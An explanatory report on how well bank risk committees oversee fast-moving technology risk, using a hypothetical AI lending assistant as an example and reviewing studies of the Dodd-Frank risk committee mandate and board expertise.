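# How well cross-functional risk committees oversee fast-moving technology risk

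## What risk committees do and how their oversight can be judged

A risk committee is a group within a firm that reviews the firm's risky activities. The members of a cross-functional committee come from the risk, legal, technology and business departments, on the theory that each knows something the others miss. They meet on a schedule, read papers, and approve, change or reject departments' proposals. Banks have run such committees for decades, and regulators in the United States and Europe expect large banks to have several. More recently, companies that build advanced AI have set up their own bodies to review new models.

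Suppose a bank's cross-functional risk committee meets once a month. At one meeting, the head of small-business lending asks it to approve an assistant that will answer customers' questions about loans and fill in their applications. The assistant is built on an outside supplier's language model (software that produces text). A lawyer asks who pays for a wrong answer, and an engineer presents tests from three weeks ago. The committee has to vote that day, but the supplier updates the model about once a month and the lending team rewrites the assistant's instructions most days, so by the next meeting customers will be using a different system from the one the engineer tested. Can the committee oversee the risk, or does it only approve it? Most of the evidence comes from banks, where researchers have been able to measure some of the results.

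### The committees of a large bank

A board risk committee consists of directors and oversees how the firm measures and limits its risks, without running the business. A management risk committee consists of executives and staff from several departments, and it approves or reviews particular risks, products or systems. At a bank, the chief risk officer (CRO), who heads the risk staff, usually attends the board committee and often chairs the main management committee. Many banks add specialised committees for new products, for technology, and for the mathematical models they use in lending and trading. Committees' names and powers vary from bank to bank.

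| Committee | Who sits on it | What it reads | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board risk committee | Directors, mostly or wholly independent of management | Reports on the bank's total risk against its limits, serious breaches, draft policies | Decides on policies and limits, monitors the rest, seldom votes on a single product |
| Management risk committee | CRO, business heads, finance, legal and compliance executives | Risk reports, breaches, problems from lower committees | Accepts a risk, orders a remedy or passes the matter upward |
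| New-product approval committee | Risk, compliance, legal, technology, operations and finance staff, with the sponsor presenting | The proposal, a risk assessment, each department's comments | Approves, approves with conditions or refuses |
| Model risk committee | Heads of model testing, risk managers, departments that use the models | Test reports, the list of models in use, performance data | Approves models or restricts their use; at some banks only advises the testing unit |
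| Technology committee | Technology, security and operational risk staff; directors, where the board has its own | Reports on incidents, outages and security | Mostly monitors and passes problems upward |

JPMorgan Chase's *Management's discussion and analysis*, part of its annual report for 2025, describes how the bank divides oversight among its risk committees. The board risk committee, made up only of independent directors, approves the main risk policies and the appointment of the chief risk officer. The highest committee of managers, the Firmwide Risk Committee, oversees the risks in the business and provides "a forum for discussion" of matters that its members or other committees raise. Lower committees, for each line of business and region, have more decisive tasks. They identify risks, accept them, escalate them or require a remedy. A decision to accept a risk can therefore fall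 to a committee quite close to the people who earn money from it, and the directors may see it only as a line in a summary.

Goldman Sachs has technology committees at both board and management level. Its *Board Committees* lists a Technology Risk Subcommittee of four directors within the board's risk committee. The chief information security officer regularly briefs two management committees, the Firmwide Technology Risk Committee and the Firmwide Operational Risk and Resilience Committee, on incidents and defences, according to an extract from the bank's annual filing published by Board Cybersecurity (2024). These committees also give staff a formal way to pass problems upward. That is useful but weaker than stop authority, the power to delay or block a product, and readers cannot tell from a committee's title which of the two powers it has.

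### One proposal on its way to the board

The lending assistant starts in a business line, a unit that earns revenue by selling products or trading, and the head of that unit sponsors it. Under the three lines model, which most large banks follow, the sponsor's unit owns the risk and must identify what could go wrong, design the controls and stay within the limits. The risk function, whose staff work separately from the business lines, makes its own measurement of the risk and challenges the sponsor's account. Internal audit then checks the work of both. JPMorgan Chase counts the technology staff who serve a business as part of that business's line, so at a similar bank the engineers who build the assistant would belong to the same line as the sponsor. JPMorgan's lawyers contribute to the controls but belong to none of the three lines.

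The sponsor writes a proposal that sets out the customers, the expected revenue, the possible harms and the safeguards. The National Bank of Belgium's *New products and significant changes* restates the European rules for the next stage, under which a bank should have a written approval policy, endorsed by its governing body, for new products and markets, significant changes to existing ones and exceptional transactions. Under guidelines reproduced by the online service Better Regulation, supervisors should check that risk and compliance staff take an appropriate part in those approvals. Oversight of the lending assistant depends almost entirely on which changes count as "significant". If each monthly update from the supplier counts, the assistant comes back to the committee at every meeting, but if none does, a single vote covers a series of systems that the members never examined.

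Before the meeting, specialists test the system. JPMorgan Chase's independent Model Risk Governance and Review unit reviews and approves new models and material changes to old ones, according to the bank's *Pillar 3 Regulatory Capital Disclosures*. The US standard for such work is the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators issued in April 2026 to replace guidance from 2011. The regulators ask for "effective challenge" from people with the expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing in the organisation to get something changed. Testing generally comes before first use. If an urgent business need justifies using a model earlier, the bank should tell the people concerned about the model's limitations and consider controls such as a cap on its use or closer monitoring.

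The regulators' guidance does not cover the lending assistant. In a footnote, they exclude generative AI (systems that produce text or images) and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) as "novel and rapidly evolving", and tell banks to use their own risk management to choose the controls. Committee members will therefore find no official answer in the guidance on how much testing is enough for the assistant. The guidance is not binding even for the models it covers, and the regulators expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

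At the meeting, the members might approve the assistant for 2,000 customers, require an employee to check every application, and ask for a weekly count of errors. They would judge the proposal against the bank's risk appetite, which is the amount and kind of risk the board has agreed in advance to accept. At JPMorgan Chase, senior managers, including the chief executive and the CRO, set the risk appetite, and the board risk committee approves it. Some of it is expressed in numbers and some in words. For the assistant, a limit might be no more than one wrong statement about the cost of a loan in 10,000 conversations. Such a limit gives the risk function something to measure, and it means the committee doesn't have to debate what is tolerable just after a popular product has exceeded it.

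Suppose that in the fifth week the count comes to four in 10,000. Someone should then escalate the problem, which means passing it to a person or committee with more authority, by a set route and within a set time. At JPMorgan Chase, committees within the business can send a matter to a firmwide committee of managers, and the Firmwide Risk Committee can send it on to the directors. The CRO reports to both the chief executive and the board risk committee, and may also go straight to the board. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, wants this direct access protected. The summary in the BIS's *Corporate Governance Principles for Banks* includes the main safeguard, which is that the board or its risk committee should approve the CRO's appointment and dismissal. A CRO whom the chief executive could dismiss alone would hesitate to take bad news directly to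 the board. At JPMorgan Chase the chief executive also chairs the full board, so the independence of the risk committee's members matters more.

These routes leave a good deal to judgement. JPMorgan Chase attaches "as appropriate" to almost all of them, including the one for reporting breaches of risk appetite to directors, so a manager has to decide what is appropriate. Any exact thresholds and deadlines are in internal policies that outsiders rarely see. European regulators want at least to make clear who makes such decisions. In August 2025 the European Banking Authority proposed, in *The EBA consults on revised Guidelines on internal governance* (2025), that every board member, senior manager and holder of a key function should have a written statement of their role and duties.

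### What makes a technology risk fast-moving

A fast-moving technology risk comes from a system with three properties: it changes between reviews, past losses are a poor guide to future ones, and the people building it understand it best. A thirty-year fixed-rate mortgage has none of these properties. Its terms don't change after approval, banks have decades of default records, and a credit officer in the risk function can know as much about mortgages as the person selling them.

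The lending assistant has all three, and each weakens a different part of oversight. Because the product changes between reviews, its approval goes out of date, perhaps within days, while the record still lists it as approved. A missing or outdated history of losses makes the risk appetite hard to set, since nobody can say whether a limit of one error in 10,000 conversations is strict or lax, and a year of good results may describe versions that the bank no longer runs. Concentrated knowledge weakens challenge because the risk staff may have to ask the sponsor's own engineers what to worry about, and those engineers may not understand parts of the system themselves. The Federal Reserve and its fellow regulators warn of this problem with models from outside suppliers, who may withhold the code, the data or the method.

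These properties vary in degree and existed before AI. Some of the mortgage securities that banks built before the 2008 financial crisis had short histories, and the teams that designed them understood them better than the risk managers did. But these securities changed more slowly than software does, so evidence from banks should be more relevant to short histories and concentrated knowledge than to speed.

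### Judging the oversight

Risk committees' charters and membership lists show how they are supposed to work. Researchers and regulators have used banks' results, the committees' decisions, and inquiries into failures to find out whether they work in practice.

Results are the easiest to compare across many banks. One common measure is tail risk, the size of losses in the rare worst cases. Researchers often calculate it from share prices, by averaging a bank's returns on the worst 5% of trading days in a year and reversing the sign. With about 250 trading days, that is the worst twelve or thirteen; if the shares fell 4% on average on those days, the bank's tail risk is 4%. Another measure is the share of loans on which borrowers have stopped paying. A third, the Sharpe ratio, sets return against risk:

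Sharpe ratio = (return on the shares − return on a safe asset) ÷ standard deviation of the shares' return

The Sharpe ratio is included because lower risk is not always the right goal. Banks make money by taking risks, and a board that trusts its risk measurements more after setting up a good committee may sensibly decide to take more. Suppose a bank's shares return 8 percentage points more than a safe asset, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The Sharpe ratio is 8/20, or 0.40. The bank then improves its oversight and expands its trading, and its shares now return 12 points more than the safe asset, with a standard deviation of 25. The ratio has risen to 12/25, or 0.48, so shareholders earn more for each unit of risk, although someone looking only at volatility would think the committee had failed. A committee should aim to limit excessive risk, meaning risk for which the bank earns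 too little in return.

Even so, results are an incomplete measure of oversight. Share prices reflect losses to shareholders, but they reflect harm to customers or the public only to the extent that the bank pays for it. Tail risk, as defined above, describes a dozen bad days each year rather than catastrophes, which happen too rarely for a count to be useful. If a bank has a 1% chance of disaster each year, it has about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one. A committee that halved the annual risk would raise that figure to about 95%, so ten quiet years are almost no evidence that the committee had any effect. Banks with committees also differ from banks without them, in size and complexity among other things, so a gap in results may have another cause. Comparison is somewhat easier when a law requires banks to set up committees they had not chosen to have, as the Dodd-Frank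 Act of 2010 did in the United States.

Decisions are closer to the committee's actual work. An evaluator can count how many proposals the committee refused, delayed or changed, and check whether sponsors later met its conditions. This fits the regulators' idea of effective challenge, which requires that challengers be able to change something. But a low count is hard to interpret. If a committee approved 38 of 40 proposals in a year, it may have approved them with little scrutiny. It may also have had a large influence that the minutes barely record, because sponsors had learned what it would reject, fixed weak proposals beforehand and dropped another fifteen after a first talk with the risk staff. High counts can mislead too, since a committee can demand trivial edits or refuse safe proposals. Comparing the sponsor's first draft with the version that went into use helps, as does including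 proposals that never reached a vote, but those records usually stay inside the bank.

Inquiries after a failure can obtain such records. Investigators can read the minutes and emails, question committee members, and trace a warning from the employee who first gave it to the point where it stopped. This shows how oversight breaks down in far more detail than any statistical study. But nobody holds an inquiry into a bank where nothing went wrong, so inquiries can't show whether the committees at failed banks behaved differently from those at banks that survived. Suppose investigators examine ten failed banks and find that committees at eight of them had ignored a warning. If committees at eight in ten surviving banks also ignored warnings, the habit doesn't distinguish the banks that failed. Investigators also know the outcome, so the one correct warning stands out to them from the many false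 alarms that reached the same committee in the same months.

To judge oversight of a system like the lending assistant, an observer would have to rely more heavily on the committee's decisions, including what it asked for, what changed as a result, and whether anyone checked again after the next update. The system's record of losses is short and partly concerns versions that no longer exist, and an inquiry would come only after harm had occurred.

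## Whether having a risk committee makes a bank safer

The US Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 required publicly traded bank holding companies (companies that own one or more banks) with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee. Researchers could therefore follow banks that had chosen not to have a committee until the law required one, and compare them with banks that already had one or that the requirement didn't cover.

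### The mandate

Wishnick writes in *The Federal Reserve's Risk Committee Regime* (2026) that legislators blamed the directors of the largest banks for the 2008 crisis and wanted directors' oversight to better serve the public interest. But Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues write in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (2026) that they know of no evidence or theory from before the Dodd-Frank Act that requiring banks to have a risk committee would benefit shareholders or make the financial system more stable.

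The Federal Reserve issued the detailed rule in March 2014. It required banks with $50 billion or more to appoint a CRO, which the Act had not spelled out. Those banks had until January 2015 to comply, and banks between $10 billion and $50 billion had until July 2015 to set up a committee. Under the Federal Reserve's *Risk Committee Requirement for Bank Holding Companies* (2023), the committee must oversee only risk and meet at least once a quarter. A director from outside management must chair it, and at least one member must have experience managing risk at a large, complex financial firm. Congress raised the threshold for the committee to $50 billion in 2018, where it remains under the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Prudential Standards (Regulation YY)*. In October, Berry (2026) reported in *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* that the Fed plans to raise the sizes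 at which its tougher standards begin.

Many banks set up risk committees before the law required them. Stulz and colleagues found that 20% of banks above $10 billion had one in 2003, more than 45% did from 2007, and more than 90% did from 2014. By 2018, 54% of smaller banks also had one, although the law had never covered them. Anyone using small banks as a comparison group therefore has to check which of them had a committee.

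### Two ways to isolate the effect

Imagine that the volatility of the mandated banks' shares (the standard deviation of their returns) falls from 30% before the law to 24% after it. The committees seem to have worked. But at comparison banks, which had committees all along, volatility falls over the same years from 28% to 22%. Whatever calmed the comparison banks, perhaps the end of the crisis, presumably calmed the mandated ones too. The method called difference-in-differences subtracts one change from the other:

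Estimated effect = (24 − 30) − (22 − 28) = −6 − (−6) = 0

The mandated banks were already two points more volatile than the comparison banks before the law. Comparing the groups only after the law, when volatility was 24% and 22%, would therefore make the new committees appear to have raised risk. The subtraction removes this existing gap, but it assumes that without the law, volatility would have changed by the same amount in both groups. If the crisis hit the comparison banks harder, they had further to recover, and their larger recovery would make the mandated committees look worse than they were.

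Regression discontinuity instead compares banks just above and just below the $10 billion line. A bank with $10.2 billion in assets must have a committee and a bank with $9.8 billion need not, though the two are alike in most respects. Researchers plot risk against size and look for a sudden change at the line. If volatility rises gradually from 25% to 26% as banks grow from $8 billion to $12 billion, there is no sign of an effect. If it drops from 25% to 21% at exactly $10 billion, the committee is a likely cause, provided no other rule begins at the same size. The result holds only for banks near the line, so it can apply to a regional lender but not to JPMorgan Chase.

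### What happened at the banks that had to comply

Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues used both methods in *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk* (2024) and found no evidence that having a risk committee or a CRO changed a bank's risk. They studied banks with more than $3 billion in assets from 2005 to 2018. They measured risk mainly by the volatility of daily share returns, but also by the expected frequency of default, tail risk, the use of derivatives and the amount of nonperforming loans (loans on which borrowers have stopped paying).

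*What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, summarises the researchers' 120 estimates of how the mandate affected risk. Risk was significantly lower in 3% of them, significantly higher in 14%, and not significantly different in 83%. If the mandate had no effect, tests at the usual 5% level would still find about 2.5% in each direction by chance, so the 3% is weak evidence that the mandate reduced risk. The 14% is more than chance would produce in independent tests, but these tests reuse the same banks and years, so one oddity in the data can affect many results.

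*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version, gives the group sizes and a good idea of what the oddity might be. It covers 94 banks up to 2015. Of these, 52 were above $10 billion both when the Act passed and in mid-2014, the date that counted for compliance. Only 14 of them had no risk committee in 2010. Those 14 are the mandated banks, and the other 38 are the comparison group. The researchers dropped the years between the Act and each bank's compliance, so for a bank that set up its committee in 2012, the "before" period ends in 2010 and the "after" period starts in 2013.

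| Average daily volatility | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 banks without a committee in 2010 | 2.6% | 1.7% | −0.9 points |
| 38 banks that already had one | 2.9% | 1.6% | −1.3 points |
| Difference between the changes | | | +0.4 points |

The difference is not statistically significant, and it shrinks to 0.1 points after adjusting for size, capital, lending and other characteristics. Volatility fell in both groups mostly because the crisis ended. With the same adjustments, it was 1.1 points lower after the Act than before, but only 0.2 points lower if 2008 and 2009 are left out. The researchers' graphs also show that risk rose more during the crisis at the comparison banks than at the mandated ones, so the comparison makes the mandate look somewhat worse than it was.

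This problem affects the result for CROs more. Only four banks had to appoint one, against 19 that already had one, and volatility at the four was 0.4 points higher than expected from the comparison. That difference is 23% of the median for the whole sample and is highly statistically significant, but it disappears when 2008 and 2009 are excluded. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin found that banks took on more derivatives after hiring a CRO, but a result from four banks coming out of a crisis adds little support to that finding.

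One measure, however, showed lower risk. With the crisis years excluded, the probability of default within a year, as estimated by the rating firm Moody's, fell by 0.24 percentage points more at mandated banks than at comparison banks, a large effect given that the median was only 0.41%. The researchers conclude that the effect on this measure disappears without the crisis years, but their own figures show that the effect of having a committee remains. This estimate hardly overturns the main finding, since so few of the 120 later estimates showed lower risk. Still, it would be too strong to say that the 2019 results showed no effect on any measure.

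Average daily volatility was 1.9% both at banks with $6.5 billion to $10 billion in assets and at banks with $10 billion to $13.5 billion. The formal test, which used 69 annual observations of banks with $3 billion to $17 billion in assets, found no jump in volatility at the $10 billion threshold. There were too few banks to run the test for CROs, since only three of about the right size qualified.

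Banks also used the word "risk" more often in the documents they send shareholders before annual meetings, whether or not the law had changed their committees. The average count rose from 173 to 306 at mandated banks and from 261 to 426 at comparison banks.

### Why boards choose to have a committee

Stulz and colleagues asked why a board would want a risk committee, a question most of the other studies don't address. They argue that it does for risk figures what the audit committee does for the accounts. A bank that lends to households and small firms can judge most of its risk from loan losses and similar accounting numbers, which the audit committee already checks. But a bank that trades derivatives relies on forward-looking estimates such as value-at-risk, the loss that a portfolio should not exceed on, say, 99 days out of 100. These estimates have no standard rulebook, and checking them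 takes time and specialist knowledge. A committee also has drawbacks, since directors who are not on it may stop thinking about risk, and those who are may keep information to themselves. If this argument is right, a committee should be worth having at large, complex banks and at banks with little capital to absorb a mistake, but elsewhere it should mostly duplicate the audit committee's work.

Banks' choices in 2006, well before the mandate, broadly fit the theory. Banks that were larger, more complex or more thinly capitalized were more likely to have a committee. Some banks may also have had a less respectable reason for not having one, since boards with more directors who had joined under the current chief executive were less likely to have a committee. This link was statistically significant only when the analysis controlled for all the other factors.

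Risk committees had no measurable benefit for banks during the financial crisis. Of the 61 banks with more than $10 billion in assets in 2006, 24 had a risk committee. Stulz and colleagues compared the two groups' results for 2007 and 2008, adjusting for size, complexity, capital and several features of the board. Banks with committees had no lower volatility or tail risk, no fewer bad loans, and no better share returns or Sharpe ratios, and their return on assets was lower. Members' expertise in risk didn't help either. With only 77 observations over the two years, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit, but if committees reliably kept banks out of serious trouble, the effect should have appeared in 2008.

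Stulz and colleagues then followed large banks from 2003 to 2018, before and after each set up its committee. They treated committees that began before 2010 as voluntary and later ones as mandated.

| | Voluntary committee | Mandated committee |
|---|---|---|
| Results after the bank set it up | Lower tail risk, higher volatility, lower return on equity and on the shares | No significant change in risk, loan quality or performance |
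| Results where more members had risk expertise | Fewer nonperforming loans, higher Sharpe ratio | Higher loan losses, higher return on assets and on equity |

Lower tail risk and higher volatility can go together. A bank might hedge the positions that could ruin it, which would let it lend and trade more. Its worst losses would then be smaller, but its everyday results would vary more. Returns at these banks fell, however, so shareholders were not compensated for the added volatility. The Sharpe ratio rose only where voluntary committees had expert members.

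Going from no experts to a committee where half the members were experts was associated with a fall in nonperforming loans equal to 0.25% of the bank's assets, half the 2006 average of 0.5% for banks with committees. Stulz and colleagues counted members as experts if they had experience connected with another firm's risk committee, had been a finance chief or treasurer elsewhere, or held an MBA or a master's degree in finance. They left out members who also sat on the audit committee. The definition is generous, since a director with an old MBA counts as much as one who spent years on another bank's risk committee. The measure also gives a committee with no experts the same score as no committee, so the estimate mixes the value of the experts with the value of having a committee.

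These results for voluntary committees are correlations. A board that chooses to set up a risk committee and recruit experts to it may also be tightening its lending in several other ways, and the results would then include the effects of those changes. Sorting banks by adoption date is also imprecise, because some that set up a committee in 2011 would probably have done so without the law. Counting those banks as mandated adopters makes it harder to see how voluntary and mandated committees differ.

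### What the committees' chairs described

In 2017 one of the four authors interviewed 19 chairs of risk committees, 14 of them at banks, for an average of more than two hours each. None wanted to return risk oversight to the audit committee if the mandate ended, even those whose boards had set up a risk committee only because the Act required it. All 18 who answered a question about their main contact at the firm named the CRO. The team later used two language models to classify the 14 bank transcripts. In every transcript where the point was clear, the chair or other members dealt with the CRO outside meetings without involving the chief executive. A majority also met regulators without the chief executive.

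The chairs estimated that regulation took up 54% of meeting time on average, mostly for preparing for inspections, dealing with the findings of the last one, or meeting the demands of stress tests (official exercises that estimate a bank's losses in a severe recession). At that rate, a committee that meets four times a year for four hours would have about seven and a half of its 16 hours left for everything else. It would have to fit the lending assistant into those hours along with bad loans, interest rates and fraud. It is less clear whether that is enough time. Two language models classified the chairs' answers about whether they had time for new issues. Among chairs with a clear answer, one model classified 38% as having enough time and the other 75%, which suggests that the answers were ambiguous.

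Stulz and colleagues conclude that these committees actively monitor managers rather than simply approving their proposals. The private contact with CROs supports this. But the chairs were describing their own work and had agreed to be interviewed. They were also asked how often the committee disagreed with management over risk policy, and their average answer was 1.7 on a scale from 1 (never) to 5. That figure is as hard to interpret as a low count of refused proposals.

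### The study that found lower risk

Jiang and Ji (2023) studied the same law and reached the opposite conclusion. Their paper, *Risk management committee and bank performance* (*Journal of Business Finance and Accounting*), reports that setting up a risk committee reduced banks' risk, improved loan quality and raised profits. Risk fell more at banks with more diversified assets.

They combined difference-in-differences with an instrumental variable. An instrument is something that pushes banks toward having a committee but affects their risk in no other way, and here the push comes from the Act. In its simplest form the calculation divides the law's effect on risk by its effect on the number of committees. Say that after 2010 volatility falls by 3 points more at banks the law covers than at other banks, while the share with a committee rises by 60 percentage points more:

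Estimated effect of a committee = −3 ÷ 0.60 = −5 points

This calculation is correct only if the law affects risk solely through risk committees, but Dodd-Frank also brought stress tests and the Volcker rule, which limits banks' trading on their own account, and regulators raised capital requirements in the same years. If these other rules account for 2 of the 3 points in the example, the committee's true effect is −1 ÷ 0.60, or about −1.7 points, a third of the calculated effect. Balasubramanyan and colleagues compared banks that were all above the threshold, so the effects of the other rules should largely cancel out. The other rules would explain the disagreement between the two studies if Jiang and Ji compared banks covered by the law with banks that were not, as studies that use a legal threshold as an instrument usually do.

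There is some evidence that the other rules mattered. Yilmaz (2023) finds that risk, profits and market values rose at the affected large banks after Congress loosened oversight in 2018. If the whole package of oversight holds risk down, an instrument based on the package will overstate how much the committee reduces risk. But the instrument could also understate the committee's effect, since *Lending and risk controls for BHCs after the Dodd–Frank act* reports that complex banks took more credit risk after the Act, possibly because their risk functions became weaker.

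Jiang and Ji also found that risk fell more where members were more independent, where the committee met more often and where it had more members. These are plausible conditions for good oversight, but the evidence for them is weaker than the evidence that having a committee reduces risk. The law pushed banks into having a committee, but banks largely chose how often it met and how many members it had. A board that schedules extra meetings probably already worries more about risk.

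The comparison among covered banks is more convincing evidence of what a committee adds, because it comes closer to varying only the committee. But it depends on very few banks.

### What splitting the committees did for the accounts

The mandate had at least one measurable effect on banks' accounts. Before the Act, many boards gave oversight of risk to the audit committee. The Act required a separate risk committee, which relieved the audit committee of this work. Chronopoulos, Rempoutsika and Wilson (2021), in *Audit Committee Oversight and Bank Financial Reporting Quality*, examined whether banks' financial reports improved as a result.

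The researchers looked at loan loss provisions, the money a bank sets aside for loans it expects to go bad. Managers have considerable freedom over the amount, and can set aside too much in a good year and too little in a bad one to make profits look steady. They used a statistical model to predict each bank's provisions and treated the gap between the predicted and actual amounts, in either direction, as the part managers had chosen. If the model predicts $80 million and the bank sets aside $100 million, the discretionary part is $20 million. A smaller gap indicates more reliable accounts.

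Between 2007 and 2016 the gap shrank at banks that had to split their committees, relative to banks that had already done so. Chronopoulos and colleagues attribute this to the audit committee's lighter workload, because they found worse reporting where its members also sat on other committees of the same board or on the boards of other banks. The effect disappeared when they tested 2008 as a false date for the split, as it should if the law was the cause. They also ruled out that banks had set aside more before the law simply because their loans were riskier.

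The mandate changed how boards worked. Accounts improved because one committee was relieved of a second job, but that doesn't show how well the new risk committee did that job. Better accounts should help investors and supervisors notice trouble, though this is a slower and less direct route to safety than Congress intended.

### From no average effect to no use

Risk committees could still make some banks safer despite Balasubramanyan and colleagues' null result, because the mandate mostly reached banks that had less reason to want one. Suppose a committee lowers volatility by 4 points at complex banks and does nothing at simple ones, and that all 38 comparison banks are complex and all 14 mandated banks are simple. The study would find no effect, yet abolishing the committees would raise volatility at 38 of the 52 banks. Real banks do not divide so neatly, but Stulz and colleagues' evidence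 on who set up committees early suggests that the real sample leans this way. *Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Drexel University's LeBow College of Business, 2023) offers the same explanation for the null result, that the banks able to benefit already had risk oversight functions. In their 2019 paper, Balasubramanyan and colleagues say that they cannot tell whether a bank that freely chooses a committee becomes safer.

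The mandated banks also had directors overseeing risk before the Act, either on the audit committee or as a full board. Ellul and Yerramilli, who found lower tail risk at banks with stronger risk functions, counted any board committee responsible for risk. Every bank in their sample had one in every year from 1994 to 2009. The natural experiment therefore compares a separate risk committee with oversight by an audit committee or full board. It can't show what would happen at a bank where no directors oversaw risk.

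The comparison banks also had to satisfy the Fed's rule, which required an independent chair and quarterly meetings, and supervisors could read their committees' minutes. If this made the 38 banks with existing committees safer by about as much as the mandate did the 14 banks with new ones, the difference between the two groups' changes would be close to zero, even though both groups had become safer.

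The small sample also makes the estimate imprecise. In the 2019 version, a mandated committee was estimated to raise tail risk by 0.4 percentage points, with a standard error (the typical size of the estimate's random error) of about the same size. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a fall of 0.4 points to a rise of 1.2. The median was 3.6%, so the study could not rule out that committees cut losses on the worst days by a tenth. The test had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the true effect was at least about 1.1 points, or nearly a third of the median. Few changes to how a board organises its work could be expected to have an effect that large. The null result is therefore good evidence that mandated committees did not greatly reduce tail risk, but a modest reduction remains possible.

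An average can also hide changes in opposite directions. Balasubramanyan and colleagues suggest that, after looking harder at their risks, some banks may have decided they were taking too many and others that they could take more. They also suggest that banks may have appointed committees and officers without giving them any power. We can't tell from share prices which explanation is right.

None of these points is evidence that mandated committees work. Such committees may have a benefit that the data are too coarse to show, and the evidence for voluntary committees with expert members is still correlational. Wishnick doubts that the mandate was designed to produce the safety Congress wanted. Shareholders prefer more risk than is good for the public, because the public bears part of the worst losses. He argues that the Fed has done little to make the committees put the public's interest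 first, whether through their stated purpose and membership or through their members' pay and liability. A committee could therefore serve shareholders well without reducing the risk to the public.

Wishnick's main examples are from 2023. Silicon Valley Bank's mandated committee tolerated breaches of important internal risk controls and approved transactions that increased the bank's exposure to rising interest rates. The bank's failure cost the federal deposit insurance fund $16.1 billion. Credit Suisse's US risk committee had earlier allowed lending to a single family's investment firm, on which the bank lost $5.5 billion. Two failures can't show how often mandated committees fail. Wishnick's remedies include writing public safety into the committees' charters, changing how members are paid, and taking action against individual directors whose committees fail at their basic task. None of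 these remedies applied to the banks in the natural experiment, so its null result isn't evidence against the remedies.

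## What members need to know, and how expertise can raise risk

Whether expertise lowers or raises risk depends largely on what the experts know and what they are trying to achieve. Stulz and colleagues found fewer bad loans where voluntary risk committees had more expert members, and the Federal Reserve requires at least one. But before 2008, banks with more financial experts on their boards took more risk, and they then did worse in the crisis. Banks with a chief risk officer also used more of the riskiest derivatives.

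### What counts as expertise

On the committee that reviews the lending assistant, an engineer who knows the product can explain why a language model sometimes produces a false interest rate, and which instructions make that rarer. She may still misread the test results. Say the bank tries the assistant in 10,000 conversations and finds no wrong statement about the cost of a loan. That looks like proof that the assistant meets the limit of one error in 10,000. But an assistant with exactly that error rate would pass such a test without a single error more than a third of the time:

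(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.37

To bring the chance down to 5%, the bank would need about 30,000 conversations without an error. A risk manager who knows how to measure and limit risk would ask for the larger test. But he may not know which questions are most likely to produce errors, and the test would prove very little if all 30,000 questions were easy.

Experience of past failures prompts different questions. A former operations manager who watched a faulty update spread through a payments system overnight might ask who can switch the assistant off at 2 a.m., and whether that person needs permission. The engineer and the risk manager might not think to ask this. Such experience can also mislead members, because the next failure may be nothing like the ones they have seen.

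None of this knowledge helps if members keep it to themselves. They also need independence, meaning the willingness to use what they know to challenge a colleague's proposal. An engineer may see a flaw in a proposal but say nothing because its sponsor influences her promotion. A retired judge on the board may be willing to object but unable to tell which objections matter. Researchers can't observe willingness, so they usually count the directors who have no job at the bank and no close business ties to it. This is a rough substitute, since a director without ties may still admire the chief executive or want to stay on the board.

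### Financial experts on boards before the crisis

After the 2008 crisis, many commentators blamed bank directors who did not understand finance. Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2010) tested that explanation in *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking*. They studied US commercial banks, savings and loan associations and investment banks with more than $1 billion in assets, covering 193 to 322 firms a year from 2003 to 2008.

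They counted an independent director as a financial expert if he or she worked at a financial institution, had a finance job at another kind of company, taught finance, accounting, economics or business, or invested professionally. By this definition, experts made up 22% of independent directors in 2003 and 27% in 2008. About a quarter of the firms had none. JPMorgan Chase had two among its 12 independent directors at the start of the crisis. The definition mostly captures familiarity with finance, so a hedge fund manager and a professor of accounting both qualify even if they have never set a risk limit or seen a bank fail.

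| | Where more independent directors were financial experts | Where more directors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Risk implied by share prices before the crisis | Higher, especially at large banks | Lower |
| Capital before the crisis | Lower at large banks | No link |
| Real estate lending before the crisis | No link | No link |
| Share returns in 2007 and 2008 | Lower, most reliably at large banks | Mixed results |
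| Likelihood of receiving government rescue money | No link | Higher |

Banks with more financial experts on their boards also had better share returns in 2006, so investors seem to have liked the extra risk while returns were good. In the published version of *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014) describe expertise as weakly linked to good performance before the crisis and strongly linked to poor performance during it.

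The draft's result for share returns in the crisis disappeared in the full sample once the researchers adjusted for real estate loans, mortgage securities and reliance on deposits. It remained only among banks of above-median size (more than roughly $3 billion in assets). This adjustment may go too far, because if expert directors encouraged a bank to buy mortgage securities, comparing it only with banks that held just as many would hide some of the experts' influence.

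The definition of an expert also matters. Minton and colleagues note that Fernandes and Fich, who measured expertise by directors' average years of banking experience, got very different results for the same crisis. Minton and colleagues attribute this to the different measure, along with differences in the banks and controls. Ten years inside a bank and a career in private equity both provide some financial expertise, but there is little reason to expect them to affect a vote about risk in the same way.

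### Did the experts want the risk or misjudge it?

One explanation is that expert directors understood the risk and wanted the bank to take it on shareholders' behalf. Suppose a bank has $95 of insured deposits, on which it pays no interest, and $5 of shareholders' money. A safe portfolio will be worth $102 at the end of the year, which leaves shareholders with $7. A risky portfolio will be worth either $115 or $85, with equal probability. Shareholders get $20 if it is worth $115 and nothing if it is worth $85, in which case the deposit insurer pays the missing $10.

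Shareholders' average return from the risky portfolio = (20 + 0) ÷ 2 = $10

The risky portfolio is worth $2 less on average than the safe one, yet shareholders gain $3 by choosing it, because the insurer loses $5. A director who understood the portfolio and saw the job as serving shareholders would have voted for it, while one who didn't understand it might have refused. On this account, directors' expertise worked as the owners intended, and more training would not have protected the public.

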